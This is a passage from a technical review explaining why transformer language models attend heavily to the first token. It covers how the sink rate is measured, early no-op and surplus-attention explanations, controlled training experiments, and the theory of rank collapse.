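# Why Transformers Attend Heavily to the First Token: Over-Mixing and Rival Explanations

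## Attention, the first token, and how a sink is measured

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, regardless of the token's meaning. In models that read text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the pattern in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When they replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, the model still attended heavily to those positions, which showed that the pattern depends more on position than on meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that about 78% of the attention heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average.

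This is odd because attention is the only way information passes between tokens. A head that puts nearly all of its attention on a token with little content seems to waste its capacity, and Barbero and colleagues call the allocation "in many ways 'wasted'". The pattern appears during ordinary training without anyone building it into the model, so the question is why training would produce it.

### How a head works

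A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Many models put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which has no content of its own, in front of the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (126 in Llama 3.1 405B). Each layer has an attention part, where a token's vector takes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, where a small network transforms each vector separately.

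The attention part consists of several heads that run side by side, each with its own learned weights. The design goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. For every token, a head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together determine how much $i$ takes from $j$, and the value of $j$ is what it takes. To get there, the head computes a score for each pair, the dot product of query and key divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. (Without the division, scores would tend to grow with $d$.) The softmax function turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values:

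$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Both sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask. The model learns by predicting the next token, which would be trivial if a token could use later tokens. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the mask adds $-\infty$ to the score of every later token before the softmax. Since $\exp(-\infty)=0$, those tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

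The layer then joins the outputs of its $H$ heads end to end, multiplies the result by another learned matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the vector $x_i$ that came in:

$$x_i' = x_i + W_O\left[z_i^{(1)};\dots;z_i^{(H)}\right]$$

The addition is the residual connection. The feed-forward part has one too, and adds its own output to $x_i'$. Real models also rescale the vectors, a step called normalization that these formulas leave out. Attention adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so if all the heads produce something close to zero, the vector leaves the attention part almost unchanged.

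The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for a given token always sum to one, and much of the later argument depends on this constraint. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a head must therefore distribute all of its attention even when the query matches nothing in the text.

The causal mask lets every later token attend to the first token, whereas the last token of a text can be attended to only by itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so $\alpha_{11}=1$ in every head of every layer, and each head's output for it is its own value vector. Gu and colleagues point out that no other token therefore affects the first token's vector, at any depth. If a model always begins with the BOS token, the keys and values at that position are thus the same for every text, which gives every later token a fixed vector to attend to.

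### A head with four tokens

The table below uses invented numbers for a head whose vectors have only two entries and a text of four tokens. It follows the fourth token, which can attend to all the others. On the left there is no sink. On the right the first token has a high score and a value close to zero, and nothing else has changed.

| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Score, with sink | Weight, with sink | Value, with sink |
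|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.134 | (2, 0) | 5 | 0.958 | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.366 | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.018 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.134 | (4, 2) | 0 | 0.006 | (4, 2) |
| 4 | 1 | 0.366 | (2, 4) | 1 | 0.018 | (2, 4) |
| **Output** | | | **(1.54, 2.46)** | | | **(0.16, 0.12)** |

Without the sink, the exponentials of the scores are 1, 2.72, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 7.44. Dividing each by that total gives the weights, and the output has a length of about 2.9. Suppose the fourth token's own vector is (3, 1), this is the only head, and $W_O$ changes nothing. The residual connection then produces (4.54, 3.46), which is a large change even though no score stood out to single out a relevant token.

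Other scores would not have made the output much shorter. Because the weights are positive and sum to one, the output always lies inside the quadrilateral whose corners are the four values. The point of that quadrilateral closest to zero is (1, 1), so the output's length cannot fall below 1.41.

With the sink, the exponential of the first score is 148.4, much larger than the others. The first token therefore gets almost all the attention weight. Its value is close to zero, so the output shrinks to a length of 0.2 and the fourth token moves only from (3, 1) to (3.16, 1.12).

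The small update comes from the combination of a high weight and a small value norm, which is the length of a token's value vector. If the first token had kept its old value of (2, 0) while its score rose to 5, the output would have been (1.98, 0.12), and every token that attended to the sink would have received nearly the same update. Trained models show this combination. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value norm is far below the average of the other tokens, even though the vector from which the model computes that value is far longer than theirs. The extreme entries that make this vector so long are known as massive activations.

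Attending to a sink therefore keeps the update small. This does not explain why training would favour small updates in so many heads at once.

### The sink rate

A large model has thousands of heads, too many to inspect one by one; Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128. Gu and colleagues therefore proposed a single number, which most later work has adopted under the name of sink rate or sink metric. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and a text of $T$ tokens, take the average attention that the first token receives:

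$$\bar\alpha^{(\ell,h)}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i1}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, and divide by the number of heads in all $L$ layers:

$$\text{sink rate}_\epsilon=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\left(\bar\alpha^{(\ell,h)}>\epsilon\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (Anyone who looks up the formula in Barbero and colleagues will find the two indices of $\alpha$ the other way round. By their own definition of the weights, that would describe the attention the first token pays to others, so it is presumably a slip.)

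The sink rate depends heavily on the threshold. In a hypothetical model with two layers of five heads, the ten averages are 0.05, 0.12, 0.25, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62, 0.77, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.96. Seven exceed 0.3 and three exceed 0.8, so the sink rate is 70% with a threshold of 0.3 and 30% with a threshold of 0.8. Gu and colleagues chose 0.3 because they wanted a threshold that was reasonably strict but not too sensitive to the length of the text. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value.

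In real models, raising the threshold can lower the sink rate slightly or sharply. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, measured several models on identical 64-token texts without a BOS token. As the threshold rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the rate fell from 93% to 81% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 87% to 61% for Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. The gap can be larger across a wider range of thresholds. For Llama 3.1 8B, Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *ValueDiff*, list a rate of 80% at a threshold of 0.3, while Barbero and colleagues report 46% at 0.8. The prompts differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Park and colleagues' main text is also slightly inconsistent with their table, since it gives 86 to 90% for the Llama 3 models, which is higher than any rate in the table.

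The rate is a share of heads, but it is easily mistaken for a share of attention. Barbero and colleagues write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model falls on the BOS token, but they are referring to the finding that 78% of heads pass the threshold. That finding alone implies only that the first token gets at least about 62% of the attention (0.78 times 0.8), though the true share may well be higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, Park and colleagues report that 80% of heads exceed 0.3 and that the BOS token receives an average of 59% of the attention of later tokens.

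Text length also affects the measured sink rate, partly because of simple arithmetic. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a weight of 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second token, 1/3 from the third, and so on. These weights average 0.52 in a text of four tokens, so a head with no preference would count as a sink at the usual threshold. The average falls to 0.21 with 16 tokens and 0.07 with 64. Kiya and colleagues saw this effect when they fed models a single token repeated 16 times, an input on which attention spreads out almost evenly. Llama 2 7B appeared to have sinks in 96% of its heads at a threshold of 0.2, but in practically none at 0.3. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, more noticeably at strict thresholds. They recommend comparing models only at a fixed length, and used 64 tokens themselves.

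The sink rate can also depend on whether the text begins with a BOS token. For Mistral 7B, Kiya and colleagues measured a rate of 98% with the BOS token and 3% without it. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rate fell only from 99% to 92%. Some models, then, attend to whatever token comes first, while others depend heavily on the BOS token. A sink rate is hard to interpret unless we know whether the text began with one.

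Averaging over layers also hides differences between them. In Llama 2 7B, Xiao and colleagues found that heads in the first two layers attend mostly to recent tokens, and that the strong preference for the first token appears only in later layers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that at a threshold of 0.4, the sink rate in Qwen3 4B is 60% over all layers and 75% without the first sixteen. At a threshold of 0.3, the same paper reports 70% without the first layer, whereas Park and colleagues, who used prompts of 2,048 tokens, report 55%. Leaving out one layer can't explain a difference of fifteen points. The texts are a more likely cause, and the disagreement suggests that rates from different papers can be compared only roughly.

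In some architectures, later tokens cannot always attend to the first token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS alternates ordinary layers with sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that once the first token has dropped out of the window, its weight is zero by construction, so a zero there is not evidence that the sink has gone. This does not fully explain the 3% rate that Park and colleagues report for GPT-OSS 20B, because their figures are near zero in every layer, including those where the first token remains visible.

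Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe another criterion in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. A token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average total across tokens by some large factor, for instance 1,000. Whether this is stricter than a threshold of 0.3 depends on the length of the text. The weights each token assigns sum to 1, so the average total received is also exactly 1. A factor of 1,000 therefore rules out sinks in any text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, and in a text of 2,000 tokens it requires an average weight above 0.5.

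Su and colleagues also insist that the essential feature of a sink is the mismatch between how much attention a token receives and how little it contributes, so high attention alone does not make a sink. The sink rate is computed only from the attention weights, so it measures the attention but not the contribution. In the four-token example, the fourth token gives the first one a weight of 0.958 whether the first token's value is (0.1, 0) or (2, 0), so the sink rate is the same in both cases.

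## Early explanations and the first controlled training runs (2019–2024)

Researchers noticed the pattern several years before it had a name. The models they studied up to 2024 were small or have long been superseded, and later studies revised several of the early explanations. But the idea that a head needs somewhere to put surplus attention came from this work, and most later accounts either build on it or argue against it.

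### No-op attention and null attention (2019)

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 attention heads of BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. BERT's input contained two separator tokens, one at the end of each passage. In 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, most 128 tokens long, more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to these two tokens. If attention had been spread evenly, they would have received about 1/64 of it.

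One possible reason was that the separators collect a summary of the passage for other tokens to read. They would then have to attend widely over the text, but they gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. The behaviour of individual heads suggested something else. In one head, the direct object of a sentence attends to its verb, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to a separator is a "no-op", which a head falls back on when its function does not apply. (Research on active and dormant heads took up this idea in 2024.)

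To test it, they computed how strongly BERT's training loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separators becomes high, the response to those weights is very small. Since a head's output $z_i$ is a weighted sum of values, the response is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\cdot v_j$$

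A value vector close to zero makes this product close to zero, as expected of a no-op. The product is also small if the value vector is long but points in a direction that hardly affects the loss, so the test supports the idea but doesn't prove it. The test also covers only small changes, so it doesn't show what would happen if the separators were removed.

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) reported the left-to-right version of the pattern in the smallest GPT-2 model. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token of a sentence, and in some heads more than 97% did. The sentences averaged about 28 tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given the first token about 14%. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" because attention seemed to go to the first token by default when there was nothing relevant elsewhere.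 They did not test this explanation; they were studying grammar and left the first token out of their analysis.

### Dropping the first tokens (2023)

The first token became a practical problem when Xiao and colleagues tried to run language models on very long texts. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so the memory it needs grows with the text. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. When Xiao and colleagues did this with Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, keeping 1,024 tokens at a time, the perplexity rose to 5,158. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 5 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing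 those first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

The four-token example from the previous section shows how this can happen. With the sink, the fourth token's output has a length of 0.2. If we delete the first token, softmax divides the same exponentials by a much smaller total, and the weights of the other three tokens rise from 0.018, 0.006 and 0.018 to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The output becomes (1.47, 2.84), sixteen times as long. In a real model this would happen in many heads at once, and later layers would receive vectors unlike any in training.

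The damage varied widely between models. The table gives perplexities on 400,000 tokens of text, with the total number of stored tokens held constant for each model.

| Model | No initial tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Xiao and colleagues write that models generally need four initial tokens for a full recovery. By their own figures, only Llama 2 7B needs more than one, and the other three models recover fully with one.

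They argue that because attention weights must sum to one, a head has surplus weight whenever a token's vector already contains what the model needs for its prediction. During training, the model learns to put this surplus on certain tokens, which act as sinks. The first tokens are the easiest to train as sinks because nearly every later token can attend to them.

If that is right, a token that exists only to absorb surplus weight should take over the role. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training three models of 160 million parameters, including an ordinary one and one that began every training text with the same learnable token. With a single initial token kept, perplexity was 18.49 for the ordinary model and 18.01 for the model with the learnable token, which needed no further initial tokens. The two models had similar accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. But the model with the learnable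 token depended far more on its sink. With no initial tokens kept, its perplexity was 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model.

The remaining model used a variant of softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one. This is equivalent to adding an invisible token whose key and value are both zero. The change helped only partly, and the model still relied on other initial tokens, probably because a zero key always produces a score of 0. To give the invisible token 95% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, a head would have to push all the other scores down to about −10.

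### Changing one training setting at a time (2024)

Gu and colleagues trained a much larger set of models from scratch to find out which conditions produce a sink. Their standard model followed the Llama design, with 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, excluding the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. They trained it on 5 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, for 20,000 steps of a million tokens each, or about four passes over the data. They measured the sink rate at their usual threshold and text length, without a BOS token.

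Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. The final sink rate was 18%, or about 15 of the 80 heads, far below the 99% measured in Llama 3 8B. These runs therefore show how sinks begin in small models, not what a large model looks like. Because each head accounts for 1.25 percentage points, differences of a few points mean little.

The table lists some of the runs. Validation loss, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on, so lower is better.

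| Change to the standard run | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learning rate doubled | 32.2% | 3.70 |
| Learning rate quartered | 2.9% | 3.92 |
| Learning rate quartered, four times as many steps | 6.3% | 3.67 |
| No weight decay | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| Weight decay of 5 | 0.0% | 5.24 |
| No position encoding | 20.4% | 3.81 |
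| Learned position vectors | 33.1% | 3.79 |

Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, delayed the sinks and left fewer of them, even when longer training compensated for the smaller steps. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, increased the sink rate up to a point, but very strong decay ruined both the model and its sinks. Sinks also formed without weight decay, so it cannot be their cause. Sinks still formed when the batch size, the number of heads, the feed-forward network's activation function or the position of the normalization step changed.

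The amount of data mattered more. Gu and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed and cut the data in stages from 5 billion tokens to 50 million, and the sinks disappeared. With so little text, a model also overfits, meaning it memorizes its training data and gets worse on anything else. They argue that overfitting isn't the reason, because the sink rate in the runs with 50 and 100 million tokens stayed below 1% throughout training. But those models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks appear in the standard run, so it is hard to tell from these runs whether sinks need varied data or whether memorization stopped them from forming.

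### Why the first position

Attention sinks can form without a position encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the sequence. Gu and colleagues trained models with five kinds of encoding and one model with none. All six had sinks, with rates between 18% and 36%. The causal mask alone must therefore make the first token distinctive enough for a sink to form.

A model that has a position encoding can nevertheless come to rely on it. GPT-2 XL adds a learned vector for each position. On texts that repeat a single token, 62% of its heads had a sink on the first token. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for the first and fifth positions, 58% of heads had a sink on the fifth token and only 1% on the first.

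Changes to the training data could also move the sink. When a random token replaced the first token of every training text, the sink stayed in first position and the sink rate rose to 27%. With random tokens in the first two positions, the sink moved to the second. When every training text had the same fixed token in second or third position, about 70% of heads had a sink on that token and none had one on the first. A fixed token in first position raised the sink rate there to 74%, four times the rate in the standard run.

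The choice of which tokens count toward the loss also matters. Ordinary training never requires a model to predict the first token, because nothing comes before it. Gu and colleagues exempted the first five tokens, and the sink then appeared on one of those five, not always the first. This run also used a different attention mask, which in this kind of training usually lets the exempt tokens attend to each other in both directions, so the loss may not be the only reason the sink moved.

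They also limited how far back each token could attend. Tokens close enough to the beginning to attend to the first token still used it as a sink. For later tokens, the oldest token in view did not become a sink, and with a small window no sinks formed at all. This fits the collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw, since the oldest token left in their store had been an ordinary middle token when the model computed its key and value. It also fits their finding that the model remained accurate with a slower method, which recomputed all the recent tokens from scratch for each new token. The model then processed the oldest remaining token as the first, so that token could presumably serve as a new sink.

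### The first token's key as a bias

A bias, in a neural network, is a learned constant that the network adds whatever the input. Gu and colleagues argue that the key of the first token works in much the same way. The dot product in an attention score depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$q_i\cdot k_1=\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_1\rVert\cos\theta$$

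In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key is shorter than the average key, which on its own would bring its attention score closer to zero. The score is high because the key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Most tokens therefore give the first token a high score, whatever they are.

If a bias is all the model needs, it should be possible to supply one directly. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key $k^*$ and fixed the corresponding value at zero. With $s_{ij}$ for the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, the output becomes

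$$z_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}\exp(s_{ij})\,v_j}{\exp(s_i^*)+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})},\qquad s_i^*=\frac{q_i\cdot k^*}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The extra key appears only in the denominator, so it can take weight from the tokens but cannot pass on information. In the trained model, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. The massive activations on the first token disappeared, and the validation loss was 3.72, practically the same as before. Adding a learned value vector without a key had no such effect, and the sink rate on the first token stayed at 17.5%.

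If $k^*$ is zero, the extra term equals 1, and the formula becomes the softmax variant that Xiao and colleagues tried. A learned key instead gives each query its own score, so a head can put a lot of weight on the extra key for one token and very little for another.

In further runs, Gu and colleagues replaced the extra key's zero value with a fixed vector of increasing length. At a length of 1, 70% of heads still had a sink on the extra key. The share fell to 44% at a length of 5 and to 1.5% at 20, by which point 26% of heads had a sink on the first token again. The validation loss barely changed. This is the paper's best evidence that a sink has to contribute little, because when the model could not remove the extra key's output, training produced a sink on the first token that contributed less.

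### Replacing softmax

The surplus-weight explanation predicts that sinks should vanish if the weights no longer have to sum to one. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with the sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-s_{ij}\right)}$$

A score of −5 gives a weight of 0.007. A head can assign such a score to every token, which brings its output close to zero without a sink.

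When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with unnormalized sigmoid attention, the sink rate fell from 18% to 0.4%, and the validation loss improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. Because sigmoid weights do not sum to one, they divided each weight by the total before computing the rate. When they made this division part of the model itself, the rate rose to 30%. The two sigmoid models differ only in this division, so the comparison isolates its effect. In models with 1 billion parameters, the largest they trained, the rate was 45% with softmax and 2.5% with unnormalized sigmoid attention. The sigmoid model also had no massive activations, and it remained stable when they trained it further on about 200,000 conversations.

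In another design, a small network processed the queries and keys, and the weights could be negative. Sinks were absent even with a form of normalization, perhaps because positive and negative contributions can cancel out. In general, sinks seem to appear when weights can't be negative and must sum to a fixed total. Gu and colleagues say only that sinks stem "at least partially" from this dependence between weights.

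### Whether sinks help the model

These runs show much more clearly when sinks appear than what a model gains from them. Among the small models, sink rate and validation loss were not consistently related. The model with the lowest loss in the table, 3.67, had a sink rate of only 6%, though it also trained for four times as long. Stronger weight decay more than doubled the sink rate and made the loss worse. Sigmoid attention gave a slightly better loss than softmax at 60 million parameters but a slightly worse one at 1 billion (3.10 against 3.07). At the larger size, a small benefit from sinks would be hard to separate from other differences between the two kinds of attention. Among published models, Meta's OPT family has stronger sinks than the Pythia family at similar sizes, yet Gu and colleagues found comparable accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short texts.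 They concluded that any benefit to a model's performance remained unclear.

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) took a more negative view. It reports that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium, and suggests that this may be a symptom of a flaw in the transformer design and that a good model could do without it. The collapse that Xiao and colleagues observed does not refute this, because it shows only that a model trained with a sink depends on it. The models with extra keys likewise became much worse when Gu and colleagues removed those keys, but a model trained without a sink might still perform as well.

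It also remained unclear why training favours small updates in so many heads. The sigmoid runs cannot answer this, because a sigmoid head can produce a small output without a sink, regardless of why training favours small outputs. Gated attention, which lets a model shrink a head's output directly, later offered another way to study the question in larger models.

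## Why repeated attention makes tokens alike (2021–2024)

Research on a topic other than sinks suggested a possible reason for training to favour small updates. Several groups of theorists had been studying what happens to a text's tokens when a model has many attention layers or the text is very long. A head's output is a weighted average, and averages differ less than their inputs, so attention tends to make tokens more alike. Eventually they can become so similar that the model can no longer distinguish them. Most of the results are theorems about simplified transformers, so their relevance to real ones depends on what the simplification removes.

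### Three tokens and ten layers

Suppose a text has three tokens whose one-entry vectors are 0, 1 and 2. Each layer has one attention head, with no residual connections or feed-forward networks, and each token's value is its current vector. All scores are equal, so each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The first token stays at 0, the second becomes the average of 0 and 1, and the third becomes the average of 0, 1 and 2. One layer therefore turns (0, 1, 2) into (0, 0.5, 1), and the next turns that into (0, 0.25, 0.5).

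A simple measure of how much the tokens still differ is their distance from the mean. For $T$ tokens with mean vector $\bar x$, it is

$$\mu(X)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

This distance is zero only if all the tokens are identical. For 0, 1 and 2, the mean is 1 and the distance is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. Each layer halves the distance, so after ten layers it is 1.41/1,024, or about 0.0014. All the tokens are then at or near 0, the value of the first token. This convergence towards one common vector is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one.

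The first token attends only to itself, so its value never changes. Each layer moves the other tokens' values closer to it, so they end up at the first token's value. A longer text does not slow this down. If 100 tokens start with the values 0 to 99, their values also halve at every layer, because the average of the whole numbers from 0 to $k$ is $k/2$.

The attention weights in this example never change, so every layer multiplies the remaining differences by the same factor, here 1/2. The distance therefore shrinks exponentially, and after $L$ layers it is $(1/2)^L$ times what it was. Other fixed weights would give a different factor, but it would still be constant in the long run. The collapse could speed up from layer to layer only if the weights changed.

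### When the weights depend on the tokens

In a real head the weights do change, because the head computes them from the tokens. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) showed in *Attention is not all you need* how much difference this makes in a network with only attention layers, where every token can attend to every other.

Their argument begins by writing each token as a common vector plus a remainder. Softmax ignores any amount that is added to all of a token's scores at once. Once such amounts drop out, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ has two parts: one that depends only on $j$, and one that depends on the product of the two remainders. If the remainders are small, their product is tiny. All tokens then have almost the same attention weights, so they all receive almost the same average. The weights differ by an amount proportional to the square of the remainders, and the head multiplies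 these weights by the remainders once more. If $r_\ell$ is the size of the remainders after layer $\ell$, this gives

$$r_{\ell+1}\le c\,r_\ell^{\,3}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad r_L\le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,r_0^{\,3^L}$$

The constant $c$ depends on the size of the weight matrices. (Dong and colleagues measure the remainders from the closest common vector in a different norm, but the idea is the same as the distance from the mean.)

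The depth $L$ appears in an exponent of an exponent, hence the term "doubly exponential". With $c=1$ and remainders of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Halving would take 26 layers to get that far. The bound guarantees collapse only if the weight matrices or the initial remainders are small enough, though Dong and colleagues found that collapse was widespread in practice even outside that range. With several heads per layer, $c$ grows in proportion to their number. (The over-mixing explanation of 2025 rests on a different bound for several heads.)

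The doubly exponential rate does not carry over to models that read from left to right, which are the ones with sinks on the first token. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that the proof works only if every token can attend to all others. In the three-token example without the causal mask, equal scores would give every token the same average, 1, and the collapse would be complete after a single layer. With the mask, the first token can attend to one token, the second to two and the third to three, so their weights can't become the same however alike the tokens are. Once the tokens are nearly identical, their scores are nearly equal, and the collapse proceeds by steady halving, as in the example.

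### What residual connections change

Dong and colleagues also examined what the parts of a transformer other than attention do. They describe a network as a collection of paths, each going through one head per layer. Residual connections let a path skip layers. In a network with two layers of two heads each, one path then skips both layers, four go through a single head, and four go through two. The long paths still collapse, but the short ones preserve differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues suggest that these short paths keep real transformers from degenerating.

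They proved only that there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which the distance never shrinks, at any depth. Nothing guarantees that training finds one of them. In their example, all value matrices are zero, so attention adds nothing to any token. A head with a sink comes close to this because its output is nearly zero.

Feed-forward networks can also counteract the collapse by amplifying small differences between tokens. More amplification slows the collapse further but makes the model more sensitive to small changes in its input. Dong and colleagues measured how much tokens still differed from one another in three well-known models, before and after training. With attention alone, the tokens quickly became alike, and residual connections did the most to counteract this.

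Whether a sink helps or harms depends on the residual connection. Suppose the second and third tokens of the example give the first one 95% of their attention and divide the rest evenly among the other tokens they can attend to. Without a residual connection, one layer turns (0, 1, 2) into (0, 0.05, 0.075). The distance from the mean drops from 1.41 to 0.05, so nearly all the differences between tokens are lost. Evenly spread attention would have reduced it only to 0.71. A residual connection adds the head's output to the old values, which gives (0, 1.05, 2.075), so the tokens hardly move. Evenly spread attention would have given (0, 1.5, 3). For the tokens to stay this close to their old values, the first token's value must also be small, as it is here.

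### Collapse at the start of training

Residual connections slow the collapse but do not always stop it. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) studied networks with residual connections and random weights, as they are before training. They multiplied each attention layer's output by a factor $\alpha_1$ before adding it to the layer's input. In an ordinary transformer, $\alpha_1$ is 1.

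The total squared length of the token vectors has two components. One is the part that all tokens share, $S=T\lVert\bar x\rVert^2$, and the other is the part that distinguishes them, $D=\mu(X)^2$. From the formulas of Noci and colleagues it follows that the ratio of their expected sizes grows by a constant factor per layer:

$$\frac{S_L}{D_L}=(1+\alpha_1^2)^L\,\frac{S_0}{D_0}$$

Suppose a text has 128 tokens, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Then $S_0$ is 1 and $D_0$ is 127, so the shared part is less than 1% of the tokens' total squared length. With $\alpha_1=1$, the ratio of the shared part to the differences doubles at every layer. After 12 layers it is 4,096 to 127, and the shared part makes up 97% of the total. The residual connections keep the differences from shrinking, but the shared part outgrows them. If $\alpha_1^2$ is instead 1 divided by the number of layers,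 here 1/12, the ratio after 12 layers is only 2.6 to 127, and the shared part is 2%. Noci and colleagues recommend this kind of scaling because it limits the growth at any depth.

The 97% figure agrees with *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), which finds that all tokens in an untrained model become nearly identical after just 12 layers. The paper also finds that dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, is enough to keep the tokens from becoming fully identical.

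Collapse also makes it harder for a model to learn where to attend. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the loss. If all tokens are identical, their values are identical too, and any weighted average of them gives the same result. Changing the queries or keys shifts attention but doesn't change the output, so their gradients are zero. The value matrix still has a gradient, because changing it changes the average. When Noci and colleagues trained translation models of increasing depth, the deeper models started with more closely aligned tokens and had more trouble escaping that state.

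The analysis assumes that attention is spread evenly over all tokens, without a causal mask, and it leaves out normalization and the nonlinear part of the feed-forward networks. Attention is roughly even in an untrained model, but not in a trained one. Sinks are also unlikely to keep tokens from becoming alike in an untrained model, since they appeared only after about 1,000 training steps in Gu and colleagues' small models.

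### Masks

Wu and colleagues extended the theory to causal masks and sliding windows. Their bound for a network of attention layers is

$$\mu(X_L)\le C\,(1-\epsilon^{\,r})^{L/r}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the smallest weight that any token gives to a token it can attend to. The number $r$ is the radius of the mask. It counts how many layers it takes for information from one central token to reach all the others. With the ordinary causal mask, the central token is the first one, and $r$ is 1 because every later token can attend to it directly. With a sliding window, information has to travel in several steps, so $r$ is larger and the bound falls more slowly.

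The effect is visible even with three tokens. If each token can attend only to itself and the one before it, (0, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0.5, 1.5) after one layer, because the third token no longer attends directly to the first. After ten layers, the distance from the mean is 0.0092, almost seven times as large as with the full causal mask. The tokens still converge to the first token's value, but more slowly.

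The bound also allows slower collapse when $\epsilon$ is small, that is, when attention is concentrated on a few tokens. A sink makes $\epsilon$ small by leaving very little weight for everything else, but this doesn't show that it slows collapse. The bound is only an upper limit on the distance that remains, and a looser limit doesn't mean that the distance is larger. In the example with 95% of the attention on the first token, $\epsilon$ is 0.025, yet without a residual connection the tokens collapse much faster than under even attention. Wu and colleagues analyse a network without residual connections, so their result can't show what a sink would do in a real model.

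### The dispute over normalization

Dong and colleagues claimed that layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales the vectors between layers, plays no role in rank collapse. They argued that normalizing amounts to changing the weight matrices, and that multiplying by a matrix cannot increase the rank. However, their formula rescales each entry position by the same amount for all tokens, whereas LayerNorm in a transformer rescales each token's vector by its own amount. Neither kind of rescaling can raise the rank in one step, but collapse happens gradually over many layers, and repeated rescaling can preserve a difference between tokens that would otherwise fade.

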